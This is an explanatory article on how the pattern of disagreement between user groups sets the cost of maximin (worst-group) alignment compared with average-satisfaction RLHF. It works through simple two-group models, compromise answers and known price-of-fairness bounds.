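# How the pattern of disagreement between groups sets the cost of maximin alignment

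## What maximin alignment is and how its cost is counted

Maximin alignment, also called worst-group training, is a way of training one AI model for groups of people who want different things from it. The developer estimates how well the model satisfies each group, then trains it to raise the satisfaction of the least satisfied group. The usual alternative is average-satisfaction alignment, where the developer maximises satisfaction averaged over all users, so each group counts in proportion to its size. Sometimes the two methods produce nearly the same model. When they don't, moving from the average to the maximin leaves some users less satisfied. The size of this cost depends largely on the pattern of disagreement, meaning how often the groups disagree and whether any available answer suits all of them.

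### From human choices to a trained model

Both methods build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls RLHF the predominant method for aligning large language models. RLHF learns from people's choices between texts because people struggle to give a paragraph a meaningful score but can say fairly reliably which of two paragraphs they prefer.

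Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. Next, they have it write two responses to the same prompt and ask a person which is better, and they repeat this many times. They then fit a separate model to these choices, called the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that score highly.

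Fitting the reward model takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $r$ is the score. When the scores are equal, the person has a 50% chance of picking each response. The chance of picking the higher-scoring response is 73% when it leads by one point and 95% when it leads by three. The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

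This formula's predictions depend only on the gap between two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no prediction, so comparisons can show how much better one response is than another but not how good either is in absolute terms. This causes a problem when we want to know which of two groups is worse off.

The reinforcement learning step has a safeguard in it:

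$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this step. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the probabilities that $\pi$ gives to different responses have drifted from the original ones, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for this drift. Without the penalty, as Rawat explains, training drives the model towards strange responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Under this objective, the best model's probability for each response is the original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

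(Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains the language model on the comparisons directly. DPO rests on the same Bradley-Terry assumption, and it pools people in the same way.)

### What pooling does to a minority

Nothing in this procedure records who made each choice. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, worked out what follows when the people choosing belong to groups with different preferences. The choice probabilities in the pooled data are a weighted sum,

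$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_g w_g \, P_g(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x),$$

where $P_g$ is the probability within group $g$ and $w_g$ is that group's share of the feedback. A single reward model fits the data best when it reproduces this sum. So it averages the groups by size, or more exactly by how much feedback each one supplied, which matches their share of users only if the labellers are a fair sample.

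Suppose 80% of labellers always prefer response A to response B and 20% always prefer B. The reward model averages the two groups into an 80% preference for A, which under the Bradley-Terry model is a score gap of about 1.39 points. Reinforcement learning then starts from a model that gives A and B equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives A 80% of the time, matching the share of labellers who prefer it. With $\beta = 0.25$, it gives A 99.6% of the time, so the optimisation has nearly eliminated the response that 20% of labellers prefer.

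Chakraborty and colleagues also measured the averaging step by itself. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different tastes, trained a single reward model on the mixture, and checked how often it predicted each group's choices. When the groups were the same size, its accuracy was about 67% for one and 70% for the other. At ten to one, it was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is below chance. Most of the minority's drop had already occurred at two to one, where its accuracy was 49%.

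Ordinary RLHF is not quite the same as average-satisfaction alignment. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a pooled reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here measures how often a response beats a randomly drawn alternative. This ranking reflects how many people prefer a response, but mostly not how strongly they prefer it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) makes a similar distinction with a different argument. At the solution standard RLHF finds, the welfare effects of giving slightly more weight to individual training comparisons average to zero, whereas a model that maximised total welfare would need every one of those effects to be zero.

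*Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the gap with a toy case. Half the population values option A at 1, option C at just under 1, and option B at 0. The other half swaps the values of A and B. Each option wins half of its pooled comparisons, so the reward model scores all three equally and the trained model picks among them at random. If C is worth 0.9 to everyone, random picks give an average satisfaction of about 0.63, while always answering C would give 0.9.

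The cost of maximin has to be measured from the model that maximises average satisfaction. Somebody who starts from an ordinary RLHF model instead might find that moving to a maximin model raises average satisfaction, and conclude that fairness has no cost or is even a net gain. In the toy case, the average would rise because pooling had done so badly.

### The two objectives

Take two groups, with a fraction $p$ of all users in the larger one. Write $U_{\text{maj}}(\pi)$ and $U_{\text{min}}(\pi)$ for how satisfied the majority and the minority are, on average across prompts, with model $\pi$. Leaving out the KL penalty, which is the same in both, the objectives are:

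- average-satisfaction alignment: $\;\max_\pi \; \left[\, p\,U_{\text{maj}}(\pi) + (1-p)\,U_{\text{min}}(\pi) \,\right]$
- maximin alignment: $\;\max_\pi \; \min\left\{\, U_{\text{maj}}(\pi),\; U_{\text{min}}(\pi) \,\right\}$

The average weights each group by its population share $p$, but the maximin does not, so a group with 3% of users gets the same protection as a group with 45%.

Chakraborty and colleagues took the maximin objective from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. It is called the egalitarian rule in that field, and they cite the economist Amartya Sen for it. The philosopher John Rawls made the idea famous. His difference principle requires economic inequalities to benefit the least advantaged as much as possible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*. Rawls applied the principle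 to income, wealth and powers, and economists took a while to notice that he did not mean utilities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*. Maximin alignment applies the rule to something like utility, so Rawls's arguments don't automatically carry over. Maximin alignment also doesn't rest on the maximin rule for choosing under uncertainty, which picks the option with the best worst case. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, called that rule and the maximin criterion for distribution "very different things".

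Sen (1974), in *Rawls versus Bentham*, compares the utilitarian and maximin objectives by considering a transfer of income from one person to another. A utilitarian, who maximises the sum of welfare, approves if the recipient gains more than the giver loses. Under maximin, the transfer goes ahead if the recipient is the worst-off person and gains anything at all, however much the giver loses, provided the giver doesn't end up worse off than the recipient was before. Maximin can therefore have a high cost, because it doesn't limit how much everyone else gives up for a small improvement at the bottom.

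Sen also pointed out that utilitarians have to compare *gains and losses* between people, while followers of maximin have to compare *levels* to know who is worst off. Pairwise choices don't reveal levels, because adding ten points to all of a person's utilities leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Whoever trains a maximin model therefore has to compare groups by a standard from outside the choice data, and which standard they choose matters. For example, Group Robust Preference Optimization minimises the largest training loss of any group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) objects that this doesn't control how far each group falls short of the best it could have had. Training could focus entirely on a group whose preferences are merely hard to predict.

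### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

Economists already have a name for the cost of a fair rule. As Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, recount, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis coined "price of fairness" in 2011 for the fraction of total utility that a planner loses by choosing the fair allocation over the one with the highest total. The definition is still in use; *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) applies it to dividing up indivisible goods. For a fixed set of users, totals and averages give the same fraction, so for AI models:

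$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{W_{\text{avg}} - W_{\text{mm}}}{W_{\text{avg}}}$$

$W_{\text{avg}}$ is users' average satisfaction with the model that maximises that average, and $W_{\text{mm}}$ is their average satisfaction with the maximin model. The price cannot be negative, because no model gives a higher average than the first.

The majority's loss is how much satisfaction the larger group gives up in the same move, and the minority's gain is how much the smaller group picks up. Here is an invented case, with satisfaction running from 0 to 1:

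| | Share of users | Average-satisfaction model | Maximin model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80% | 0.90 | 0.76 | −0.14 |
| Minority | 20% | 0.40 | 0.76 | +0.36 |
| Average user | | 0.80 | 0.76 | −0.04 |

The price of fairness is 0.04 out of 0.80, or 5%. The majority loses 0.14, about 16% of its previous level, and the minority gains 0.36. All three figures describe the same change of model, and a reader given only the 5% figure will badly underestimate the loss to the majority, who make up four-fifths of users.

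A single identity ties the numbers together:

$$W_{\text{avg}} - W_{\text{mm}} = p \times (\text{majority's loss}) - (1-p) \times (\text{minority's gain})$$

Average satisfaction falls by less than the majority's satisfaction because the minority's gain offsets part of the loss, and the size of that offset depends on $p$. If the majority were 95% of users and the satisfaction figures in the table stayed the same, the price of fairness would rise from 5% to about 13%, even though no individual in either group would be better or worse off than before.

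Averaging over groups instead of users gives a different answer. In the table, the plain mean of the two groups rises from 0.65 to 0.76, because the minority counts as half the population. Experimenters do report this mean; Chakraborty and colleagues give it even for models trained on ten-to-one data. It's reasonable to want to know, but it doesn't measure the price of fairness.

The price of fairness also depends on where the satisfaction scale puts zero. Because the price is a ratio, adding 1 to every satisfaction figure in the table would cut it from 5% to about 2% without changing anybody's situation. Raw Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so they can't go into the formula as they stand. One fix is to rescale each group's scores so that its favourite response gets 1 and its least favourite gets 0. This gives every group the same maximum, which Cao and colleagues consider harmless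 when utilities merely represent each person's preferences among the options, but illegitimate when the numbers mean something in themselves, such as years of healthy life after a kidney transplant. An AI model's answers can involve either case, since choosing between two birthday poems is mostly a matter of taste but choosing between two pieces of medical advice is not.

### Disagreement at the margins and disagreement throughout

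The next question is what makes this cost large or small. Two groups who use the same assistant might like the same answers on nearly everything, such as working code, correct arithmetic and clear directions, and disagree on only a few prompts, perhaps about tone or religion. Two other groups might prefer opposite responses on practically every prompt. The objective and the group sizes are the same in both cases.

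When two groups prefer the same response, giving it raises both the average and the minimum satisfaction, so both objectives favour it. The two trained models can therefore differ only on contested prompts, where the groups prefer opposite responses, and the fraction of prompts that are contested, $d$, limits how much the models can differ. When $d$ is small, the minority also does fairly well under average-satisfaction alignment, because it usually wants what the majority wants.

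Directly opposed groups, who disagree on all or nearly all comparisons, have no such shared ground. If each contested prompt has two possible answers and everyone cares equally, the average-satisfaction model always gives the answer the larger group prefers. The maximin model can help the smaller group only by switching some of those answers to the ones the smaller group prefers. Each switch makes more people worse off than better off, so average satisfaction must fall.

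Two groups can have different preferences without being opposed. In one of their experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a small language model, GPT-2, to write film reviews for two invented groups. The majority, which supplied 80% of the feedback, cared only that reviews were positive, while the minority cared only that they were short. Training with a standard single reward model produced long, positive reviews, which failed the minority even though a review can be both positive and short. If the majority had wanted long reviews, no review could have fully satisfied both groups, and any gain for the minority would have been a loss for the majority.

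## How shared, disputed and compromise answers set the cost

In a small quantitative model of these cases, two groups use the same assistant, and the larger group makes up a fraction $p$ of all users. They want opposite answers on a fraction $d$ of prompts and the same answer on the rest. An answer that both groups favour is worth 1 to each. A contested prompt has only two possible answers, each worth 1 to the group that favours it and 0 to the other. Everyone cares equally about every prompt, which isn't true of real users but keeps the arithmetic simple.

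### The cost when there is no compromise

Both kinds of training give the agreed answer wherever there is one, so only the contested prompts matter here. Let $q$ be the fraction of them on which the assistant gives the majority's favourite. Then:

$$U_{\text{maj}} = 1 - d(1-q), \qquad U_{\text{min}} = 1 - dq$$

These two always add up to $2-d$, so whatever one group gains by a change in $q$, the other group loses. Average satisfaction weights them by group size:

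$$W = p\,U_{\text{maj}} + (1-p)\,U_{\text{min}} = 1 - d\,\big[\,p(1-q) + (1-p)q\,\big]$$

The square bracket is the fraction of users who miss out on a typical contested prompt. If $p$ is above one half, this fraction is smallest at $q=1$, when the assistant sides with the majority every time and only the minority misses out. So under average-satisfaction alignment the majority gets 1, the minority gets $1-d$, and the average user gets

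$$W_{\text{avg}} = 1-(1-p)d.$$

Under maximin alignment, the developer keeps shifting contested answers towards the worse-off group until the two groups are level. This happens at $q = 1/2$. Everyone then gets $1 - d/2$, and so does the average user. The drop in average satisfaction and the price of fairness are therefore:

$$W_{\text{avg}} - W_{\text{mm}} = d\left(p - \tfrac12\right), \qquad \text{price of fairness} = \frac{d\left(p-\frac12\right)}{1-(1-p)d}$$

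The majority's loss is $d/2$, and the minority's gain is also $d/2$. With 80% of users in the majority, the figures are:

| Contested share $d$ | Average user, average-satisfaction model | Average user, maximin model | Price of fairness | Majority's loss | Minority's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.99 | 0.975 | 1.5% | 0.025 | 0.95 → 0.975 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 3.1% | 0.05 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
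| 50% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 16.7% | 0.25 | 0.50 → 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 37.5% | 0.50 | 0 → 0.50 |

The cost rises a little faster than $d$ because it is a fraction of average satisfaction, which falls as disagreement grows. At the top of the table, where the groups disagree little, the minority gets 0.95 even from a model that ignores its wishes on every contested prompt, and the maximin model lowers average satisfaction by 1.5%. At the bottom, the minority gets nothing from the average-satisfaction model, and the maximin model lowers average satisfaction by more than a third.

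For a fixed $d$, the price grows with the size of the majority, but it never exceeds $d/2$. So a developer who knows that two groups disagree on 10% of prompts also knows that the price is at most 5%, without having to find out how big the groups are. (This does depend on everyone caring equally.)

The bottom row of the table, where the groups disagree about everything, has a counterpart in research on voting. In *Price of Fairness in Budget Division and Probabilistic Social Choice*, Michorzewski, Peters and Skowron (2020) studied voters who divide a shared budget between projects. Each voter's utility is the fraction of the budget that goes to projects they approve of. In the opening example, six voters approve only of project *a* and four approve only of project *b*, so total utility is highest when *a* gets the whole budget. This is the two-group model with $p = 0.6$ and $d = 1$. Maximin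 would choose an even split, which lowers average utility from 0.6 to 0.5, a price of one sixth. Michorzewski and colleagues think a 60/40 split looks more appropriate, which would give an average utility of 0.52.

The majority's satisfaction can be plotted on the horizontal axis of a graph and the minority's on the vertical axis. Economists call the best achievable combinations the frontier. Here it is a straight line from $(1,\,1-d)$, where the majority gets its way on everything, to $(1-d,\,1)$, where the minority does. Average-satisfaction alignment leads to the majority's end of this line, and maximin leads to the midpoint. When $d$ is 5%, the line is short and close to $(1,1)$, so the two models can't be far apart. When $d$ is 100%, the line runs from one axis to the other.

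### Groups of equal size

If the two groups are the same size, the price of fairness is zero for every value of $d$, even when the groups disagree about everything. Switching a contested prompt from one group's favourite answer to the other's pleases as many people as it disappoints, so average satisfaction is $1-d/2$ at every point on the frontier. A developer who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer one point to another, and training might end up at any of them, including an end where one group gets everything it wants. Maximin selects the midpoint without lowering average satisfaction.

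When $d=1$, average satisfaction is 0.5 under both methods, because every answer leaves half the users dissatisfied. The price of fairness measures only the loss that maximin adds to the loss the conflict already causes.

The result is also sensitive to small differences in group size. Suppose the groups are directly opposed and the majority has 51% of users. The average-satisfaction model now gives the majority its favourite answer every time, because that is very slightly better on average. Switching to the maximin model halves the majority's satisfaction, from 1 to 0.5, but lowers average satisfaction by only about 2% because the other 49% of users each gain 0.5.

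For directly opposed groups, the price depends on how unevenly the population is split. It is 0 at 50/50, 16.7% at 60/40, 37.5% at 80/20 and 47.4% at 95/5. The majority's loss is 0.5 in all of these cases except the tie, where it could be anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on where training ended up.

### What a compromise answer changes

Most prompts have more than two possible answers. If a user asks whether a city should close its centre to cars, an assistant could argue for closing it, argue against it, or set out each side's arguments. The third answer might be acceptable to both groups even if it is neither group's favourite.

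Suppose every contested prompt has a compromise response worth $c$ to each group. If $c$ is below one half, the maximin model does not use it, because alternating between the two favourites gives each group one half on average. If $c$ is above one half, the maximin model gives the compromise on every contested prompt, and each group gets $1-d(1-c)$.

Average-satisfaction alignment has to choose between two ways of answering a contested prompt. The majority's favourite is worth $p$ to the average user, because a fraction $p$ of users get 1 and the rest get 0. The compromise is worth $c$ to the average user, because everyone gets $c$. When $c$ is smaller than $p$, the average-satisfaction model keeps giving the majority's favourite, and the move to maximin costs the average user

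$$W_{\text{avg}} - W_{\text{mm}} = d\,(p - c).$$

When $c$ is at least $p$, the compromise is at least as good for the average user as the majority's favourite. The maximin model is then also among the best models for the average user, so the price of fairness is zero.

With directly opposed groups ($d=1$), the price of fairness works out as follows:

| Value of the compromise $c$ | 60/40 split | 80/20 split | 95/5 split |
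|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.7% | 37.5% | 47.4% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 25.0% | 36.8% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 12.5% | 26.3% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 15.8% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 5.3% |

The average-satisfaction model will use a mediocre compromise when the groups are close in size, but against a 95% majority, the compromise has to be nearly as good for the majority as its own favourite. A developer serving a small minority should therefore expect some cost even when decent compromises exist, although a good one keeps the cost small. In the bottom right cell of the table, the majority's satisfaction falls by 0.1 and the minority's rises from 0 to 0.9.

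(There is an oddity in how the majority's loss behaves. It is $d(1-c)$ while $c$ is below $p$, and it drops to zero once $c$ passes $p$. The majority isn't suddenly happier with the maximin model at that point. The average-satisfaction model has started giving the compromise too, so the majority has already made the sacrifice before anybody mentions fairness.)

On the graph, a compromise pushes the middle of the frontier outwards. The straight line becomes two straight pieces that meet at a corner, where both groups get $1-d(1-c)$. Between the majority's end of the frontier and this corner, the majority loses $d(1-c)$ and the minority gains $dc$. If $c = 0.9$, the minority gains nine units for every unit the majority loses. As $c$ approaches 1, the corner approaches $(1,1)$, and the outcome is nearly the same as if the groups agreed. The film reviewers in the GPT-2 experiment were in this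 position, because a short, positive review gave each group everything it asked for.

The condition that $c$ must reach $p$ depends on both groups valuing the compromise equally. Suppose the groups are directly opposed, the majority has 80% of users, and the compromise is worth 0.9 to the majority but only 0.6 to the minority. Always giving the compromise yields an average of 0.84, which beats the 0.80 from always giving the majority's favourite, so the average-satisfaction model uses the compromise. This leaves the minority worse off than the majority, so the maximin model gives the minority's favourite on about 23% of prompts and the compromise on the rest, which brings both groups to about 0.69. The price of fairness is nearly 18%, less than half of the 37.5% it would be with no compromise available.

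Börgers and Postl (2009) studied almost exactly this choice in *Efficient compromising*. Two agents rank three options in opposite orders, so both rank the middle option second. Choosing the middle option is efficient when its weighted total utility is higher than that of either agent's favourite. If the weights are the group sizes and both groups value the middle option at $c$, choosing it is efficient when $c$ exceeds $p$.

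In Börgers and Postl's set-up, everyone knows both rankings, but each agent's utility for the middle option is private. They found that no decision rule can get the agents to reveal these utilities truthfully and also make the efficient choice every time. Training a model on rankings raises a related problem, because rankings don't show how much each group values the middle response. Two groups might rank three responses in opposite orders whether the middle one is worth 0.2 or 0.9 to them, and the cost of maximin depends heavily on which it is.

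Knowing $c$ also means putting both groups on the same scale. *Compromise by “multimatum”* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) explicitly uses a common numerical scale for two agents' preferences to define an efficient compromise between them. It then gives a procedure for reaching that compromise, in which the agents take turns proposing sets of options for the other to choose from. The result is for two strategic players who know what is on offer, and a few million users rating chatbot answers are not much like them. But both cases need a common scale, because "acceptable to both" has no definite meaning without one.

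### A ceiling on accuracy

Researchers often can't observe satisfaction, so they measure how accurately a reward model predicts each group's choices. Conflict between groups limits this accuracy too, and the limit is easy to derive.

Suppose both groups judge the same set of comparisons and prefer opposite responses on a fraction $d$ of them. A single reward model ranks the two responses one way or the other. It can be right for both groups on the comparisons where they agree, which contributes $1-d$ to each group's accuracy. On a contested comparison it is right for exactly one group. Adding up the two groups' accuracies gives

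$$A_{\text{maj}} + A_{\text{min}} \le 2(1-d) + d = 2 - d,$$

so the lower of the two accuracies can be at most $1 - d/2$. With 10% of comparisons contested, no single ranking can be more than 95% accurate for both groups. With 40% contested the ceiling is 80%, and for groups that disagree on every comparison it is 50%, which is what a coin flip would achieve. More data or a larger model won't raise the ceiling, because it comes from asking one ranking to match two contradictory sets of choices.

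The inequality also limits how much two groups can disagree, given a single reward model's accuracy for each. If the model is 90% accurate for one group and 80% accurate for the other on the same comparisons, the groups disagree on at most 30% of them.

Accuracy averaged over users has a higher ceiling, $1-(1-p)d$, which a model reaches by always choosing the majority's answer. The same limit applies within a single group whose members disagree. *TASTE* (2026) is a dataset of designers' judgements of AI-generated graphic designs, with five raters per pair. All five agreed on 17.3% of pairs, split four to one on 36.1%, and split three to two on the remaining 46.6%. Even a ranking that matched the majority on every pair would agree with only 74.1% of the individual votes.

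*TASTE* also reports an accuracy ceiling for models scored against the panel's majority. A model that is right on every pair with a clear majority and guesses on the three-to-two splits would score 76.7%. *TASTE* treats any accuracy above 78% as suspect, since it probably means that test data leaked into training or the labels are wrong. Some of the panel's disagreement might be random rather than a lasting difference in taste, but it limits the score in the same way.

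The accuracy ceiling doesn't determine the price of fairness. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The majority ranks A first, C second and B last, and the minority ranks B first, C second and A last. The groups disagree on all three pairwise comparisons, so no single ranking can be more than 50% accurate for both of them. But if C is worth 0.9 to each group, a model that always answers C gives everybody 0.9, and with an 80/20 split the price of fairness is zero. A ranking has to side with one group on each contested comparison, but a model can often write a compromise answer. A large share of contested comparisons therefore shows that some conflict exists, but the price of fairness depends on what else the model could have written.

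### How high the price can go

So far each group has got 1 or 0 from a favourite, with perhaps a compromise in between. Real preferences could give the frontier all sorts of shapes. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, worked out the worst case over all of them, subject to two conditions. All $n$ players must have the same maximum utility, and the planner must be able to mix any two achievable outcomes to get the outcomes in between. An assistant can do this by giving different answers on different occasions. The price of maximin then satisfies

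$$\text{price of fairness} \le 1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}.$$

The bound is 11.1% (one ninth) for two players, 25% for three, 36% for four and 44.4% for five, and it approaches 100% as the number of players $n$ grows. It is tight, meaning that for every $n$ some case reaches it.

With two groups of equal size, maximin can reduce the average user's value by at most one ninth. It doesn't reduce the average at all when the two groups are directly opposed. One case that reaches one ninth is an assistant whose users are half beginners and half experts, and which can answer each question in plain or technical language. Plain answers are worth 1 to beginners and 0.5 to experts. Technical answers are worth 0 to beginners and 1 to experts. Always using plain language gives the highest average, 0.75, with experts at 0.5. The maximin model uses technical language on a third of questions, which brings both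 groups to two thirds. The average falls from 0.75 to 0.667, a drop of one ninth. The average falls because experts care only half as much as beginners about which kind of answer they get, so a beginner loses twice as much from each switch as an expert gains.

The cost can't be worse than this. Let $\phi$ be the level that both groups reach under maximin. It is at least 0.5, because alternating between the two groups' favourites guarantees that much. Suppose another model gives the first group its maximum of 1 and the second group some amount $x$. The developer could mix this model with one that gives the second group its maximum of 1. If $x$ were greater than $2 - 1/\phi$, some mixture would leave both groups above $\phi$, which is impossible because $\phi$ is the highest level both can reach. So the other model's total for the two groups is at most $3 - 1/\phi$, and the maximin total is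 $2\phi$.

If $\phi$ is 0.5, the groups are directly opposed, and the maximin model already achieves the best possible total of 1. If $\phi$ is 1, both groups get everything they want. The gap between the best total and the maximin total is widest at $\phi = 2/3$, where the best total is 1.5 and the maximin total is about 1.33, or eight ninths of the best. When maximin leaves both groups badly off, the options were poor, and average-satisfaction training couldn't have done much better with them.

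Groups of unequal size need one more step. Multiply each group's satisfaction by its share of users, so that the majority's maximum becomes $p$ and the minority's becomes $1-p$. The sum of these scaled figures is average satisfaction. For players whose maximums differ, Bertsimas and colleagues apply maximin to the fraction of its own maximum that each player gets, which is the original satisfaction figure again. Their bound for unequal maximums therefore covers two groups of any size, and it comes to $1 - 4/(9p)$. It isn't tight in general, and Cao and colleagues found the bound that is. For two groups their formula reduces to

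$$\text{price of fairness} \le \begin{cases} \left(\dfrac{p}{2-p}\right)^2 & \text{if } p \le \tfrac23, \\[2ex] 1 - \dfrac{1}{2p} & \text{if } p > \tfrac23. \end{cases}$$

The second line is the price of direct opposition in the two-group model with $d = 1$. The table compares the three figures:

| Majority's share $p$ | Directly opposed groups | Highest possible price (Cao and colleagues) | Earlier bound (Bertsimas and colleagues) |
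|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 60% | 16.7% | 18.4% | 25.9% |
| 66.7% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| 80% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 44.4% |
| 95% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 53.2% |

When the majority has at least two thirds of users, direct opposition is the worst pattern of disagreement for the average user. At 80/20, no arrangement of strong and weak preferences can push the cost above 37.5%, provided that each group's satisfaction runs from 0 to a best achievable level of 1. When the majority has less than two thirds, a pattern like that of the beginners and experts is slightly worse than direct opposition. With two groups, the cost stays below 50% however small the minority is.

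The worst price rises with the number of groups. Cao and colleagues proved that, over all possible maximums, it approaches $1 - 1/n$ for $n$ players. The worst case has one player with a large maximum and many with tiny ones, which in the scaled version means one big group and many small groups.

Michorzewski and colleagues reached the same limit for voters dividing a budget. In their construction, a large bloc approves of one project, and each remaining voter approves of a different one. Maximin splits the money equally between all the projects, because a lone voter counts as much as the whole bloc, however large the bloc is. Similarly, suppose an assistant's users fall into ten groups that each want a different answer, with 91% of users in one group and 1% in each of the other nine. Maximin would give each answer a tenth of the time, and average satisfaction would fall by 89%, from 0.91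 to 0.10.

Maximin causes its largest loss of total welfare only when every group rejects every other group's answer. Michorzewski and colleagues remark that fairness to individuals conflicts most with total welfare when voters are "inflexible and single-minded". In another of their examples, three voters each approve of project *a* and one other project, and a fourth voter approves of those three other projects but not of *a*. Putting all the money into *a* gives the highest total welfare but leaves the fourth voter with nothing. Maximin puts 40% into *a* and 20% into each of the others, so every voter sees 60% of the money go to projects they like. This lowers total welfare by 20%, whereas the largest possible loss with four projects is 75%.

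The bounds also depend on being able to mix outcomes, as an example from Bertsimas and colleagues shows. A planner can give everything to one player, give everything to the other, or choose a split that leaves each with a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. If the planner must pick a single option, maximin selects the split, because the worst-off player then gets $\varepsilon$ instead of 0. The price is $1 - 2\varepsilon$, which approaches 100% as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, even with only two players.

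If an assistant had to answer a contested question the same way every time, maximin would choose a compromise that everybody disliked over an answer that one group loved and the other got nothing from. An assistant that can vary its answers, either between prompts or by sampling, can alternate between the two groups' favourite answers and give each group an average value of one half. In the two-group model, maximin therefore never chooses a compromise worth less than one half.

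### Rules that force equal outcomes

In the two-group model, the maximin solution leaves both groups equally satisfied only because the model is symmetric. Maximin itself requires raising the worst-off group as far as possible, even if the other group is still better off at that point. The version that Bertsimas and colleagues study goes on to raise the second-lowest player as far as possible, then the third, and so on, so it never passes up a chance to make one player better off without making another worse off.

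A rule that requires equal outcomes can throw benefits away. *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and Mu, 2021) maps the trade-off between two groups' error rates for an algorithm that makes a yes-or-no decision about each person. It compares a designer who minimises the overall error rate, a "Rawlsian" (maximin) designer who minimises the higher of the two groups' error rates, and an "egalitarian" designer who minimises the gap between them. If each group has the lower error rate under the algorithm that suits it best, nobody can justify raising both groups' errors, even on grounds of fairness. But if one group has the lower error rate under both groups' best algorithms, past a certain point the only way to narrow the gap is to make the algorithm worse for everyone. An egalitarian designer will do this, although a maximin designer never has to.

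In one of their examples, an algorithm has to predict which of two types a person is from a score that is either high or low. The score points to the right type for 75% of people in one group and two thirds of people in the other. Following the score is therefore best for both groups. Maximin and average-accuracy training both produce that rule, so the price of fairness is zero.

The groups' error rates are then 25% and 33%. Following the score less often raises both rates, but it raises the first group's faster, so the gap closes only when the algorithm ignores the score and is wrong half the time for everyone. Some people do choose a more equal allocation that leaves everyone worse off, as 31% of subjects did in a 2007 experiment that Liang and colleagues cite.

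In Liang and colleagues' model, two groups can want the same thing and still have different error rates, because the available information is better for one group. In the two-group model of an AI assistant, the groups differ only in what they want. If the contested share is zero, every answer suits both groups perfectly, and even an equality rule makes neither group worse off. Real assistants can serve one group worse for other reasons, such as having less feedback from it. A strict equality rule would then require the developer to make answers worse for the better-served group.

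Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, found that an equality rule can be ruinous even for groups that are nearly the same. They model a decision-maker, such as a bank, that uses scores to choose whom to lend to. A borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default. The fairness rule requires the two groups' average scores to be within some tolerance of each other after one round of lending.

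As the tolerance shrinks towards zero, the fraction of its profit that the bank loses in the worst case approaches 100%. One might expect this to happen only when the groups start far apart. But Jabbari and Wang proved that, for a bank that refuses loans which would both lose money and lower borrowers' scores, the loss can be just as bad when the two groups' score distributions are almost identical. (The price can be low if the bank lends over many rounds and is willing to invest in raising scores.)

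Their price is a fraction of the bank's profit, so it isn't comparable with the figures for an assistant's users, but the two prices also depend differently on how much the groups differ. A very small difference between two groups can make an equality rule expensive. In the two-group model, the price of maximin shrinks with the difference, and it is at most 0.5% if the groups disagree on 1% of prompts.

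## Why strength of preference matters as well as disagreement

The two-group model assumes that everyone cares equally about every prompt. Without that assumption, maximin can have no cost even when two groups disagree on every prompt.

Suppose an assistant gets questions on two topics, A and B, and two groups want opposite answers to every question. For the majority, which has 80% of users, getting its way is worth 0.9 on topic A and 0.1 on topic B. For the minority, it is worth 0.1 on topic A and 0.9 on topic B. If the assistant gives the majority's answers on topic A and the minority's on topic B, both groups get 0.9.

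Average-satisfaction alignment chooses this division. On topic A, the majority's answers add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to average satisfaction, while the minority's would add only 0.02. On topic B, the majority's answers would add 0.08, while the minority's add 0.18. Any change that raises one group's satisfaction above 0.9 lowers the other's below it, so maximin chooses the same division and the price of fairness is zero.

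If both groups instead put a weight of 0.9 on topic A and 0.1 on topic B, each group still prefers the same answers as before. But the average-satisfaction model now sides with the majority on both topics, so average satisfaction is 0.8 and the minority's is 0. Maximin gives both groups 0.5, which lowers the average by 37.5%. In both cases, a survey that counted disagreements would find 100%, and no single ranking could be more than 50% accurate for both groups.

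If the majority makes up a share $p$ of the population, the average-satisfaction model sides with the minority on a contested prompt when the minority cares more than $p/(1-p)$ times as much as the majority. That ratio is 4 at an 80/20 split and 19 at 95/5. Maximin also starts with the prompts where the minority cares most relative to the majority, but it stops when the two groups are equally satisfied. The further apart these two stopping points are, the more maximin lowers average satisfaction.

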